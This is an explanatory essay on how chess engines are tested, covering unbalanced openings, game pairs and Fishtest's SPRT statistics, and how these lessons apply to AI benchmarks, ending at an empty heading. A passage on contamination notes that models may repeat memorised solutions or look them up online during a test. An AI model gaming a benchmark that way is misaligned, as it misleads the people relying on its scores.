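1. They collect many different openings. TCEC's two highest leagues each draw at random from 1,000 positions, while its final uses 50 that Noomen picks.
2. They play each opening as a game pair, so that each engine gets the better side once.
3. They choose openings that give one side, usually White, a large advantage, so that the other side has to struggle for a draw.

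The third step applies only to strong engines. Weaker ones make enough mistakes to produce decisive games from balanced positions, so Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends balanced openings for them.

The best-known unbalanced sets are Stefan Pohl's Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO). *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* describes how Pohl made them. He took games between strong human players from a commercial database, cut each one off after six or eight moves, and removed duplicate positions and those where a queen had left the board. The engine KomodoDragon then evaluated each remaining position for ten seconds, which took about 80 days. Engines give such evaluations in pawns. Traditional engines put White ahead by 0.15 to 0.20 in the normal starting position, while White is ahead by 0.85 to 0.94 in Pohl's mildest set.

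Pohl tested the sets with matches of 1,000 games between Stockfish 16 and another engine, Torch 1.

| Openings, all eight moves long | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Stockfish's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 64, 916, 20 | 15 |
| UHO, White ahead by 0.85 to 0.94 | 347, 537, 116 | 82 |
| UHO, White ahead by 1.05 to 1.14 | 430, 329, 241 | 67 |

The mild UHO set raised the surplus of Stockfish's wins over its losses from 44 to 231. Giving White an even bigger advantage produced fewer draws but reduced the surplus to 189.

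The next table shows why, using pairs of games in which one engine is stronger and White has the advantage. The last column counts similar pairs in the first half of TCEC's 2026 final between Stockfish and a newcomer, Reckless, based on the game results in Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark*.

| Starting position | Stronger engine with White | Stronger engine with Black | Score of the pair | Similar pairs in 2026 |
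|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a draw | Draws | Draws | 1–1 | 5 |
| White always wins | Wins | Loses | 1–1 | 11 |
| White wins only with the stronger engine | Wins | Draws | 1½–½ | 9 |

A position that White always wins is as useless for comparing the engines as one that is always a draw. (In one of the 11 pairs, Black won both games.) Stockfish led 28½ to 21½ at that point, and its whole lead came from the nine pairs in the last row, of which it won eight.

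Fewer draws therefore don't necessarily mean a better test. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* shows that draws in the finals fell from 81 in 100 games in 2019 to 36 in 2026. But in the 2021 final that Noomen describes, one engine won 22 of the 50 pairs, or 44%, compared with 36% of the 25 pairs in the first half of the 2026 final. The finalists were different and 25 pairs is a small sample, so the share may not really have fallen, but it doesn't seem to have risen. TCEC also has to consider its audience, and Noomen prefers two wins for White to two dull draws, even though the score is the same.

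### How unbalanced is an opening?

Only a narrow range of evaluations is useful for starting positions. In *TCEC 28 superfinal book*, Noomen (2025) aimed for positions evaluated at around 1.00, on the edge between a win and a draw, and most of his choices were between 0.90 and 1.10. But he had found earlier that Stockfish's evaluation of a position could change by as much as 0.3 within a short time, more than the 0.2 width of that range.

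In the 2023 final, about half of Noomen's openings turned out to be much more or much less unbalanced than he expected. Noomen (2024), in *TCEC 27 superfinal book*, concluded that he couldn't judge them on his own computer. Other enthusiasts with faster machines helped him with the later books. For the 2025 final, Stockfish and Leela each spent seven to ten minutes on every candidate opening, using a computer with 512 threads.

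A tester can also check the starting positions by playing games from them. For *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, PavelChess took the first 500 openings of a UHO book and played Stockfish against a copy that could search only half as many positions per move. The full-strength copy won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122. If each loss came from an opening in which the same colour won both games, then the two copies won one game each in about a quarter of the openings, and those openings didn't show even this large a difference in strength. One of Stockfish's developers replied that they were monitoring the problem and saw no urgent need to change the book.

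That seems reasonable. The useless openings waste computing time, but they don't favour either version, and the balanced book that Fishtest used before 2021 gave draws in about 90% of games. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* also recommends a good way to compare books, which is to play the engine against itself for 60,000 games with clocks that differ by 30% and see which book shows the known difference more clearly. In these tests, unbalanced books have done better than balanced ones.

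### Is it still chess?

Engines would rarely reach most of these positions if they could choose their own moves. Matthew Lai gave this as a reason DeepMind used the normal starting position for AlphaZero's main result. *AlphaZero Match Conditions* quotes him calling this choice "more scientifically pure", because the programs were playing chess and not "a game that's just like chess". Posting as matthewlai, he also asked why AlphaZero's rating should depend on open positions if it could always steer the game into closed ones.

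A tester disagreed with matthewlai, arguing that AlphaZero couldn't control most openings, because the opponent also chooses moves, and that it should face varied openings like any other engine. TCEC holds that a champion should be able to handle many kinds of position, so it deliberately makes the engines, especially neural networks, play unfamiliar ones. Neural networks concentrate in training on the lines they tend to choose.

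Lai's position makes sense if the question is who would win at chess under the normal rules. But today's best engines usually draw against each other under those rules. Many people also use engines to analyse positions from human games, and an engine that would have avoided a position may still have to analyse it.

H. G. Muller raised a different objection in *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*. He argued that playing balanced and unbalanced positions "are different tasks", so the best engine for one needn't be the best for the other. Stockfish's developers had a similar concern when Fishtest adopted a UHO book. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl (2021) quotes their expectation that it would slightly favour changes that help in sharp positions.

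In Pohl's match, at least, Stockfish beat Torch from both kinds of opening, but by very different margins. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the Komodo engines, concluded in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that if some testers in a group use UHO and others use normal openings, an engine's rating will depend on how many of its games came from each.

A contributor to *The trouble with UHO* thought that changes to an engine's search would probably help with any opening book, but that a new neural network might do better with one book than another. Even so, a test that may be slightly biased is more useful than one that almost always ends in a tie.

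### AI tasks that everybody solves or fails

AI benchmarks usually give both models the same tasks rather than having them play each other, so there are no colours to swap. A task that both models always solve, or both always fail, can't show which is better, just like an opening that always produces a 1–1 pair.

Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks for version 4.0: two because models had saturated them, two because of refusals, two because solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The team considers a task saturated when every model in the latest generation of every family, including the smaller and cheaper ones, solves it five times out of five. This rule is cautious, since a single failure by the weakest of these models keeps the task in the benchmark.

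The team didn't announce a matching rule for tasks that every model fails. That makes sense, because a task that is too hard today may distinguish between next year's models, while future models are unlikely to start failing an easy one.

Removing saturated tasks helps a benchmark less than switching to unbalanced openings helps chess engine testing. Suppose Model A solves 40 of 100 tasks and Model B solves 35, including 20 that both always solve. Without those 20, A solves 20 of 80 and B solves 15. A's lead grows from 5 percentage points to 6.25, but we have learned nothing new about either model. Pohl's openings produced new wins and losses, and benchmark designers get the same benefit only if they replace the easy tasks with ones on which the models differ.

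Some saturated tasks can still be worth keeping, because a task can show what a model is able to do, while a pair of chess games shows only which engine is better. For example, it is useful to know that every model can repair a simple bug, even though that result doesn't help rank them.

### Faulty tasks

Benchmark designers have to write scoring rules for every task, and they can make mistakes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, ICML 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 using automated checks and a language model as a judge, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. A task can be defective because its instructions specify too much, its checking program specifies too little, or the software it downloads has changed since the benchmark's release.

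The repairs became version 2.1. Across 19 combinations of model and scaffold, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points. Almost 29% of the tokens that models had apparently wasted on failed attempts at the repaired tasks had gone into work that proved solvable after the repairs. Anyone judging models by the old scores would have badly underestimated some of them.

The ranking barely moved by the usual measure, Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the number of places that each of *n* competitors moved, and there are no ties, the correlation is

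ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A value of 1 means the order didn't change at all, and Buchanan and colleagues found 0.958. With 19 competitors, that is about what you would get if 12 of them moved two places each. The old version was therefore good enough to tell strong systems from weak ones, but a customer choosing between two neighbours on the leaderboard could have picked the wrong one.

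### Tasks the model has seen before

The openings used in chess engine tests are often public, so developers could prepare their engines for them. TCEC therefore uses a new set for every final. Its lower leagues reuse their sets, but each set has hundreds of positions, and TCEC picks from them at random. TCEC also disqualifies any engine that turns out to contain a hidden opening book.

An engine can become adapted to a set of openings without anybody trying to cheat. Fishtest's developers keep the changes that do well with their usual book, so some of those changes will suit that book and gain less Elo with another. Stockfish's FAQ says tests have shown this effect several times. It warns against comparing two books by playing a new version of the engine against an old one, because the new version has an unfair advantage with the book its developers used.

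The same thing can happen to an AI company that repeatedly checks its progress on a public benchmark and keeps whatever raises the score. But AI models can also learn the answers, which is a much bigger problem. An engine that has learned the first eight moves still has to play the rest of the game, and games in the first half of the 2026 final lasted between 32 and 155 moves. A model whose training data included a complete solution may only need to repeat it. If the test allows internet access, the model might also find the solution online during the test.

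Running both models on the same tasks doesn't correct for solutions seen in training. If only one model has seen them, it gets an unfair advantage. If both have, their scores are too high, and the tasks may look saturated even though similar new ones would still be hard. Terminal-Bench removed tasks with public solutions, which helps, but testers can't easily tell what a company has trained on.

The best remedy is probably to write new tasks and keep them secret until the test, as TCEC does for its finals. If that is too expensive to do every time, a tester can write a smaller set of new tasks and check whether the leading model still leads. A fall in both models' scores proves little, because the new tasks may be harder. A lead that disappears on new tasks of the same kind is a better reason for suspicion, if there are enough tasks to rule out chance.

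### What the tasks represent

Choosing benchmark tasks for how well they separate the models can change what the benchmark measures, because the tasks draw on different abilities. This is the hardest problem in choosing tasks, and it has only a weak counterpart in chess.

Suppose a software benchmark has 50 ordinary repairs, 30 tasks that involve setting up servers, and 20 that involve speeding up numerical code. Both models now solve all the repairs, so the authors replace them with 50 more numerical tasks, which are hard for everyone. Each model solves the same share of numerical tasks as before. (These numbers are invented.)

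| Kind of task | A, old version | B, old version | A, new version | B, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repairs | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | None left | None left |
| Setting up servers | 24 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Numerical code | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 21 of 70 | 28 of 70 |
| Total | 80 | 78 | 45 | 48 |

B has overtaken A because of the replacement tasks, although neither model has changed. Removing tasks that both models solve lowers both scores by the same number of points, so the removal alone would have left A ahead by 30 to 28.

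Something similar happens in chess on a smaller scale. The standard classification divides openings into five groups. Group D, which contains most forms of the Queen's Gambit, supplied nine of the 50 openings in TCEC's 2023 final but only two in 2025. An engine that played those openings especially well had less chance to show it in 2025, but most of the skills it needed were the same.

Terminal-Bench looked for the most diverse and difficult tasks it could find for version 3.0, and the best model solved about 34% of them. The tasks weren't chosen to represent the work people ordinarily do by typing commands, so the score doesn't mean the model could do only a third of that work. Removing tasks that models refuse also changes the meaning of the score. This is sensible when comparing skill, but a refusal is still a failure for a customer who needs that kind of work.

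Benchmark authors can limit the problem by deciding what kinds of work the score should represent, and in what proportions, before they see how the models do. When a task becomes too easy, they can replace it with a harder one of the same kind. They should also publish a score for each kind of task so readers can apply their own weights. Separate scores require more tasks than most benchmarks have. Version 3.0 had 74 tasks in seven areas, or about ten each, so one task would change an area's score by around 10 percentage points.

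Sometimes a task can't be made harder without changing what it tests, as when the aim is to measure performance on ordinary repairs. Authors can then keep the easy tasks as a separate test of reliability and run them many more times. A model that fails a task one time in ten still has a 59% chance of solving it in all of five runs, so five runs can easily miss a failure rate that would matter to a company running such a job a thousand times a day.

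## How many games does it take to show that one engine is stronger?

In TCEC's Season 26 final, in 2024, Stockfish beat Leela by 31 wins to 17, with 52 draws. LCZero, Leela's own project, puts Stockfish's lead at 49 Elo with a margin of error of 49. Even with 14 more wins than Leela, Stockfish's true lead could have been anywhere from almost nothing to almost 100 Elo.

### Working out the margin

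Stockfish's average score was (31 + 52/2)/100 = 0.57, and 400 × log₁₀(0.57/0.43) gives the lead of 49 Elo.

The margin depends on how much the results vary from game to game. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance between a result and the average score. A win is 0.43 above Stockfish's average, a draw is 0.07 below it and a loss is 0.57 below it:

variance = 0.31 × 0.43² + 0.52 × 0.07² + 0.17 × 0.57² ≈ 0.115

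The standard error is the typical amount by which luck moves the average over *n* games:

standard error = √(variance / *n*) = √(0.115 / 100) ≈ 0.034

About 95% of the time, the average falls within 1.96 standard errors of its true value. The 95% interval for Stockfish's score therefore runs from 50.4% to 63.6%, or a lead of 2 to 97 Elo.

LCZero lists nine finals between Stockfish and Leela, from Season 17 to Season 26. In six of them, including the only one Leela won, the winner's lead was smaller than the margin of error. Stockfish won eight of the nine, so there is little doubt that it has usually been stronger, but a single final often couldn't show it.

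Engine programmers look for far smaller differences. Suppose a change to an engine adds 2 Elo, raising its expected score against the old version from 50% to 50.288%. Suppose also that half the games are draws, which makes the variance of a single game's score about 0.125. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a useless change and at most a 5% chance of missing this one.

To meet the first condition, the tester accepts a change only if its score is at least 1.645 standard errors above 50%. To meet the second, the expected score of the improved engine has to be another 1.645 standard errors above that line. So 0.00288 must equal 3.29 standard errors:

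*n* = 3.29² × 0.125 / 0.00288² ≈ 163,000 games

| True difference in Elo | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 260 |
| 10 | 6,500 |
| 5 | 26,000 |
| 2 | 163,000 |
| 1 | 650,000 |

Halving the Elo difference between two engines quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. More draws would reduce the variance, so a given Elo difference would take fewer games to detect, but they also tend to shrink the difference itself.

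### Counting pairs instead of games

These calculations treat the games as independent, but the two games in each pair share an opening. If the opening favours White, an engine that wins with White will probably do worse with Black.

If two engines play a pair of games, swapping colors after the first, and White always wins, the pair will end 1–1 without any luck involved. A tester who counts the games separately sees a win and a loss, and wrongly concludes that chance makes the results vary a lot.

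Fishtest therefore counts pairs. A pair has five possible scores, so statisticians call this the pentanomial model, rather than the trinomial model of wins, draws and losses. The table shows a February 2026 test of a change that Stockfish's developers accepted, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026). The last column shows, by calculation, what the same wins, draws and losses would have produced if the two games of each pair were independent.

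| New version's score in the pair | Actual pairs | Pairs expected if games were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (two losses) | 317 | 2,900 |
| ½ (a loss and a draw) | 10,389 | 11,100 |
| 1 (two draws, or a win and a loss) | 22,942 | 16,400 |
| 1½ (a win and a draw) | 10,757 | 11,300 |
| 2 (two wins) | 331 | 3,000 |

One engine won both games of a pair about a ninth as often as it would have if the games were independent. The variance of a pair's average score was 0.0332, compared with 0.0645 for independent games. Counting pairs therefore takes 51% as many games to reach the same precision. In the longer test of the same change, it took 44% as many.

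The new version led by 1.5 Elo over 89,472 games. In a match of fixed length, the margin of error would be 1.6 Elo if the tester counted single games and 1.2 if the tester counted pairs, so the tester would detect an improvement only by counting pairs.

Analyzing games in pairs matters even more with TCEC's very unbalanced openings. Halfway through the 2026 final, Stockfish led Reckless with 57% of the points, the same share it got in Season 26. Treating the 50 games separately puts Stockfish anywhere from 26 Elo behind to 129 ahead, while treating them as 25 pairs puts it between 12 and 87 ahead. LCZero's margin of error for Season 26 is probably too wide because it was calculated from single games.

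The saving is much smaller with balanced openings. In the *Proper Engine Testing* example with a lead of 13.87 Elo, the pair results imply a saving of about 3%.

Michel Van den Bergh, a mathematician who worked on Fishtest's statistics, had found a strong correlation within pairs even when Fishtest used an ordinary book of two-move openings. In the discussion begun by Michel, in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, he and another member each estimated that a typical opening favoured one side by about 70 Elo. Applying the same reasoning to the February 2026 test gives

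typical advantage = √(2 × (0.0645 − 0.0332)) ≈ 0.25

so the favoured side typically scored about 75%, which corresponds to roughly 190 Elo. Van den Bergh wasn't sure that the openings explained all of the correlation, because Fishtest mostly matches engines that are nearly identical.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Stopping a match once one engine is clearly ahead can overstate its advantage. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Stockfish won five of the first ten pairs in the Season 28 final and Leela won none. If each of those wins was by 1½ to ½, Stockfish had 62.5% of the points, a lead of 89 Elo. After all 100 games, it had 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses, a lead of 52 Elo.

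Stopping early also produces false winners, because each check of the results is another chance to mistake luck for strength. If two engines are equally strong and a tester checks the 95% interval once, at the end, there is a 5% chance that it will wrongly exclude equal strength. If the tester checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first apparent winner, the chance is about 19%. With a hundred checks it is about 37%, and a tester who keeps playing and checking indefinitely will eventually find a false winner.

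One remedy is to stop a match only when the lead reaches three standard errors, as Kai Laskos recommended in *SPRT when not used for self testing*, a discussion started by Grant. He estimated that this keeps false positives near 5% in matches of between 100 and 100,000 games, though the rate slowly rises as the match goes on. He thought SPRT would be 20% to 40% faster in Fishtest's conditions.

### How SPRT works

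SPRT compares two hypotheses about how strong the new version is. The tester can check the results after every game because the stopping limits account for the repeated checks.

Suppose the first hypothesis is that the two versions are equally strong, so the new one should win 30% of its games, draw 40% and lose 30%. The second is that the new version is 70 Elo stronger, so it should win 40%, draw 40% and lose 20%. Real tests use hypotheses that are much closer together, but these keep the example short.

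A win is 40/30 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, a loss is 20/30 times as likely, and a draw is equally likely under both. After each game, the tester adds the natural logarithm of the matching ratio to a running total, which is easier than multiplying the ratios. A win adds ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288, a loss subtracts 0.405, and a draw adds nothing. The running total is called the log-likelihood ratio (LLR).

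To see where the limits come from, suppose the tester accepts the change once the results are *K* times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. Every sequence of games that ends in acceptance is then at least *K* times as likely under the second hypothesis, so acceptance as a whole must be too. The tester wants to accept 95% of the time if the second hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if the first is true, so *K* is 95/5, or 19. The upper limit is therefore ln 19, or 2.94. Swapping the hypotheses gives the lower limit of −2.94, at which the tester rejects the change.

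In this invented run, the tester checks after every ten games:

| Games | Wins, draws, losses | LLR so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4, 5, 1 | 0.75 |
| 11–20 | 3, 3, 4 | −0.01 |
| 21–30 | 5, 4, 1 | 1.02 |
| 31–40 | 4, 5, 1 | 1.76 |
| 41–50 | 2, 7, 1 | 1.93 |
| 51–60 | 4, 6, 0 | 3.09 |

The LLR passes 2.94 after 60 games, and the tester accepts the change.

The limits depend on the chosen error rates. The test in *Proper Engine Testing* used −2.25 and 2.89 because it allowed a 10% chance of missing a good change.

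SPRT usually needs fewer games than a match of fixed length. With hypotheses of 0 and 2 Elo and half the games drawn, it takes about 80,000 games on average if the true difference is exactly 0 or 2 Elo, compared with 163,000 for the fixed match. If the true difference is 1 Elo, the average is about 131,000.

SPRT can look strange when neither hypothesis is close to the truth. In *sprt and margin of error*, Kaufman described a match between two copies of Komodo, one searching eight half-moves ahead and the other seven. The hypotheses were −1.5 and 4.5 on a version of the Elo scale that Fishtest used at the time. SPRT accepted the deeper search only at 149 wins, 94 draws and 30 losses, a lead of more than 160 Elo. Kaufman found it ridiculous that one win fewer would not have been enough.

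SPRT was comparing two small differences in strength, not testing whether the deeper search was better at all, and a single win is only slightly more likely under one than under the other. Gary Linscott replied that Fishtest had chosen its settings to detect small improvements. Van den Bergh pointed out that a few hundred extra games hardly matter when most tests need thousands. Uri Blass found the delay useful. If a change failed after 1,000 games, he suspected a bug, but if it failed only after 10,000, he might try the idea again with different settings.

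### What Fishtest changes

The invented example assumed that 40% of games would be drawn, but testers don't know the draw rate in advance. Another programmer in Kaufman's discussion called fixing the rate beforehand "very dangerous" because Komodo's shallow searches had produced far fewer draws than usual.

Fishtest avoids this with a generalised SPRT, which Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes. The test estimates the probabilities of the five pair scores from the match results. For each hypothesis, it finds the probabilities that best fit the results while remaining consistent with that hypothesis, then compares how well the two sets of probabilities fit.

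Fishtest also states its hypotheses in normalized Elo, which measures a lead relative to the amount of luck in the games. Van den Bergh wrote up the idea and posted a formula for game pairs in 2017, as Michel, in *Opening testing suites efficiency*. The definition is

normalized Elo = 347.4 × (average score − 0.5) / σ

where σ² is twice the variance of a pair's average score. In the February 2026 test, σ was 0.2575, so the lead of 1.5 ordinary Elo was about 3.0 normalized Elo.

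After *n* games, the margin of error in normalized Elo is about 681/√*n*, whatever the openings or the draw rate. For 8,000 games that gives 7.6, the same figure the Stockfish project reports for matches of that length. The expected length of an SPRT therefore depends only on the two hypotheses and the true lead, all in normalized Elo. As a result, the developers don't have to adjust the hypotheses when they change the opening book.

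The same difference in normalized Elo can correspond to different amounts of ordinary Elo. Two points of normalized Elo equaled about 1 point of ordinary Elo in the February test, but they would equal only about 0.6 if 90% of games were draws and the games were independent.

If *e* is the measured lead and *e₀* and *e₁* are the two hypotheses, the LLR is approximately

LLR = *n* × (*e₁* − *e₀*) × (2*e* − *e₀* − *e₁*) / (2 × 347.4²)

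For the February test, with hypotheses of 0 and 2, this gives 2.95, and Fishtest reported 2.94.

### The current bounds

For a change meant to make Stockfish stronger, the bounds are 0 and 2 in the short test and 0.5 and 2.5 in the long one. Developers who want to remove code use a non-regression test with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 at both time controls. Chess Programming Wiki lists these bounds, and the Stockfish project used them to test changes it accepted in 2026. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) records a non-regression test from late August.

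The chance that a change passes is approximately

1 / (1 + 19^(−*h*)), where *h* = (2 × true gain − *e₀* − *e₁*) / (*e₁* − *e₀*)

The table applies this formula to the present bounds. The fourth column assumes that the change is worth the same at both time controls.

| True gain in normalized Elo | Short gain test | Long gain test | Both gain tests | One non-regression test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
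| −1 | 0.3% | 0.06% | Almost 0% | 32% |
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% | 99% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% | Almost 100% |

Changes whose gain in strength is near the middle of the bounds take longest to test. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026), a change that made Stockfish slightly faster needed 480,448 games to pass the short test, where it gained about 0.7 ordinary Elo. Stockfish's FAQ says four short games take about two minutes on one processor core, so a single core would have needed five and a half months to play them all.

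A non-regression test checks whether a change weakens an engine by no more than a small amount. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) describes a change that passed its long test with 65,927 wins and 65,943 losses. The result was good evidence against a drop of 1.75 normalized Elo, but not against a tiny drop.

Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains that simpler code is worth having even if it doesn't make the engine stronger. A neutral change can still fail, as the table shows, and a slightly harmful one can pass. Because several such losses could add up, developers need approval to use this easier test for anything other than a simplification.

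### Faulty volunteer machines

A 100-game final is short enough for viewers to spot faults by watching, unlike half a million Fishtest games. In game 43 of the Season 28 final, for example, Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug.

Fishtest instead compares each machine's pair results with the average for all machines, using a chi-squared test. A standard form of the test adds up the following for the five possible scores:

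(observed pairs − expected pairs)² / expected pairs

Suppose a machine plays 1,000 pairs of games. The average results predict about 7, 232, 513, 240 and 7 pairs with each of the five possible scores, but the machine reports 20, 300, 450, 215 and 15. The chi-squared statistic is about 60, whereas a normal machine exceeds 9.5 only 5% of the time. Because the test uses all five scores, it can also detect a machine that harms both versions equally, for example by making them run out of time at random.

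When many volunteers contribute machines, some normal machines will produce odd results by chance. Fishtest marks large deviations in yellow or red, and its FAQ says they are a concern only if the same machine keeps getting them.

This check compares each machine with the average, so it can't find a fault that most of the machines share. Stockfish's developers have to prevent such faults. For instance, in tests using more than eight threads, they disable a setting that would slow some Windows machines with several processors and bias the result.

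### False passes and exaggerated gains

Passing an SPRT shows that a change is probably worth keeping, but it doesn't accurately measure the gain. In the invented run, the new version scored 61.7% and so appeared to be 83 Elo stronger, even though the more optimistic hypothesis was a gain of only 70 Elo. A change is more likely to pass when its results are lucky, so the measured gains of changes that pass are too high on average.

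According to the FAQ, the estimates are unbiased only if the failed changes are included, so the total improvement between two versions should be smaller than the sum of the gains measured for each change. To measure the total, Stockfish's developers play the current version against an old release for a fixed number of games.

Some useless changes will also pass. If none of the nearly 13,000 changes that the developers tried for version 15 had had any effect on the engine's strength, about eight would still have passed both of today's gain tests by chance. So most of the 200 they kept were probably real improvements, but nobody can tell from the tests alone which ones weren't.

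Trying the same idea repeatedly makes a false pass more likely. With five neutral versions of an idea, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the short test, but only about a 0.3% chance that one passes both tests. The FAQ sets a limit of four or five tries. It also allows developers to combine at most two small changes that narrowly failed and test them together.

Stockfish's guidelines forbid developers to stop a standard test early, unless they discover a critical bug near the start.

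### Do gains carry over to other opponents?

Testing an engine directly against its earlier version takes far fewer games than comparing the two through their results against other opponents. Suppose 1,000 games between the old and new versions give an acceptable margin of error. With other opponents, the tester has to measure a separate score for each version, and luck in either score affects the difference between them. Each version then needs 2,000 games to achieve the same margin, or 4,000 in total.

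Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, doubted this in a long argument in *obvious/easy move*, where he used the name bob. Don Dailey, one of Komodo's developers, suggested that 2,000 new games would be enough, because the tester could reuse the old version's results. But Álvaro Begué pointed out that if the old version had been lucky, every later change would look bad. Dailey agreed. His team had seen this happen after tests of 50,000 games, when a lucky version became almost impossible to beat.

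Self-play also seems to exaggerate gains. In *Stockfish testing*, a discussion begun by Uski, the Stockfish developer Joona Kiiski estimated that gains in self-play are about twice those against other engines. In *SPRT question*, lucasart gave a factor of 1.2 as a low estimate. Neither published the matches behind these figures. Both considered the exaggeration an advantage, because larger differences are easier to detect. Testing against other engines would take about 16 times as many games if Kiiski is right, and about six times as many if the factor is 1.2.

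A change that helps in self-play could hurt against other engines, which would be worse than an exaggerated gain. Kiiski said he had never seen this happen. But Daniel José, who wrote Andscacs, spent a month testing every change against both his previous version and Stockfish, and often found that a change was good against one and bad against the other. He reported this in *Issue with self play testing*, a discussion started by CRoberson, but didn't say how many games he played. With small changes and a few thousand games, luck alone would often produce opposite results.

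CRoberson suspected that self-play could also understate a gain. A new version of his engine Ares could recognise a certain kind of attack, and it beat the old version by 28 Elo. But the old version never made such attacks, so the match didn't test whether the new one could defend against them.

In DeepMind's second AlphaZero match, the newer Stockfish's 40-Elo improvement mostly disappeared. We can't tell how much of that loss was due to the change of opponent, because the games were also much longer than those that had shown the improvement, and that alone can shrink a gain. For example, Stockfish 19's lead over version 18 was up to 44 Elo in its developers' tests, but Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, measured 30, with a margin of about 8, when each side had 30 minutes plus five seconds a move.

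SPRT is awkward to use against rival engines. Andrew Grant, who wrote Ethereal, considered testing his engine against rivals that were 50 Elo stronger on average, with hypotheses of −50 and −45 Elo. If a change passed, he would raise both by 5 for the next test. But if the first change had been worth 30 Elo, the next one could weaken the engine and still pass easily, so he would have to measure the gap again after every success.

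The best compromise is probably to use each method for a different purpose. In *Self testing vs Gauntlets*, Peeler recommends using SPRT in self-play to decide whether to keep each change, then playing varied opponents to estimate how much the finished version has gained. The second step needs far less precision than the first. If the old and new releases each play 3,000 games against the same opponents, with about as many draws as in Pohl's matches, the margin of error on the gain is about 11 Elo. That is too wide to judge a single change but narrow enough to tell whether a 44-Elo improvement has mostly disappeared.

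## Are published differences between AI models larger than the noise?

Suppose again that Model A fixes 360 of 500 software bugs and Model B fixes 345, so A leads by 72% to 69%. Chess testers would publish this lead with a margin of error. Miller (2024) observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that AI researchers commonly print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

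### Two kinds of chance

A's score depends on luck in two ways. The benchmark uses one set of 500 bugs, and A might have scored higher or lower on another 500 of the same kind. A might also fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, so a second run on the same bugs would probably give a different score.

Miller treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. If a model has some probability of solving each task, the variance of its average score over *n* tasks is

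(variance of that probability between tasks + average variance between runs of one task) / *n*

One model might always solve the same 70% of tasks and never solve the rest. Its score would be the same on every run, so luck would enter only through the choice of tasks. If another model had a 70% chance of solving each task, luck would enter only through the run. The numerator of the formula is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both cases, and you can't tell from a single run where the luck came from. Averaging several runs would reduce the noise only for the second model.

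### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If A and B had attempted different tasks, the standard error of A's lead would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²). That is about 2.9 points here, so the lead would be 3 points with a 95% margin of error of 5.6 points.

When both models attempt the same tasks, a tester can do better by taking the difference on each task. Call it *d*. It is 1 if only A solves the task, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise:

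paired standard error = √(variance of *d* / *n*)

The method is old, but much of the later work on AI benchmarks builds on Miller's account of it. The method helps for the same reason that counting game pairs helps Fishtest. A hard task tends to lower both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect.

The size of the benefit depends on how often the models disagree. Both columns below would produce the same published scores of 72% and 69%.

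| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve the task | 300 | 340 |
| Only A solves it | 60 | 20 |
| Only B solves it | 45 | 5 |
| Neither solves it | 95 | 135 |
| A's lead, with 95% margin | 3 points ± 4.0 | 3 points ± 1.9 |

A is clearly ahead only in the second column, which the percentages alone don't show. The first column is more typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of *d* is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's score. That is about half the variance you would get if the two models were tested on different tasks.

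### How many tasks does a 2-point lead take?

Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks a tester needs. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, with *K* runs of every task, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (task part + run part / *K*) / lead²

The task part and the run part are the two components of the variance of *d*. Near a score of 70%, Wang's rule puts their total at about 0.21. Wang found that the run part is usually the larger one, so suppose that it is 0.14 and the task part is 0.07. A lead of 2 points then requires:

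| Design | Variance used | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each model, one run | 0.42 | 8,200 for each model |
| Same tasks, one run | 0.21 | 4,100 |
| Same tasks, five runs | 0.098 | 1,900 |
| Same tasks, unlimited runs | 0.07 | 1,400 |

Running 1,900 tasks five times takes more than twice as many attempts as running 4,100 tasks once. But extra attempts only cost money, while good tasks are scarce, so repeating tasks is often the only practical choice. Some benchmarks have far fewer than 1,900 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89. With one run of 500 tasks, a lead must be at least 5.7 points for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

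Repetition can help much more when the models are closely related. In one of Wang's examples, two models trained from the same starting point differed so little in which tasks were hard for them that the task part of the standard error was only a sixth of the run part. Averaging each model's results over five successive checkpoints raised the lead from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Comparing such closely related models is the nearest AI equivalent of Fishtest's comparisons between almost identical engines.

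### How much does a score change between runs?

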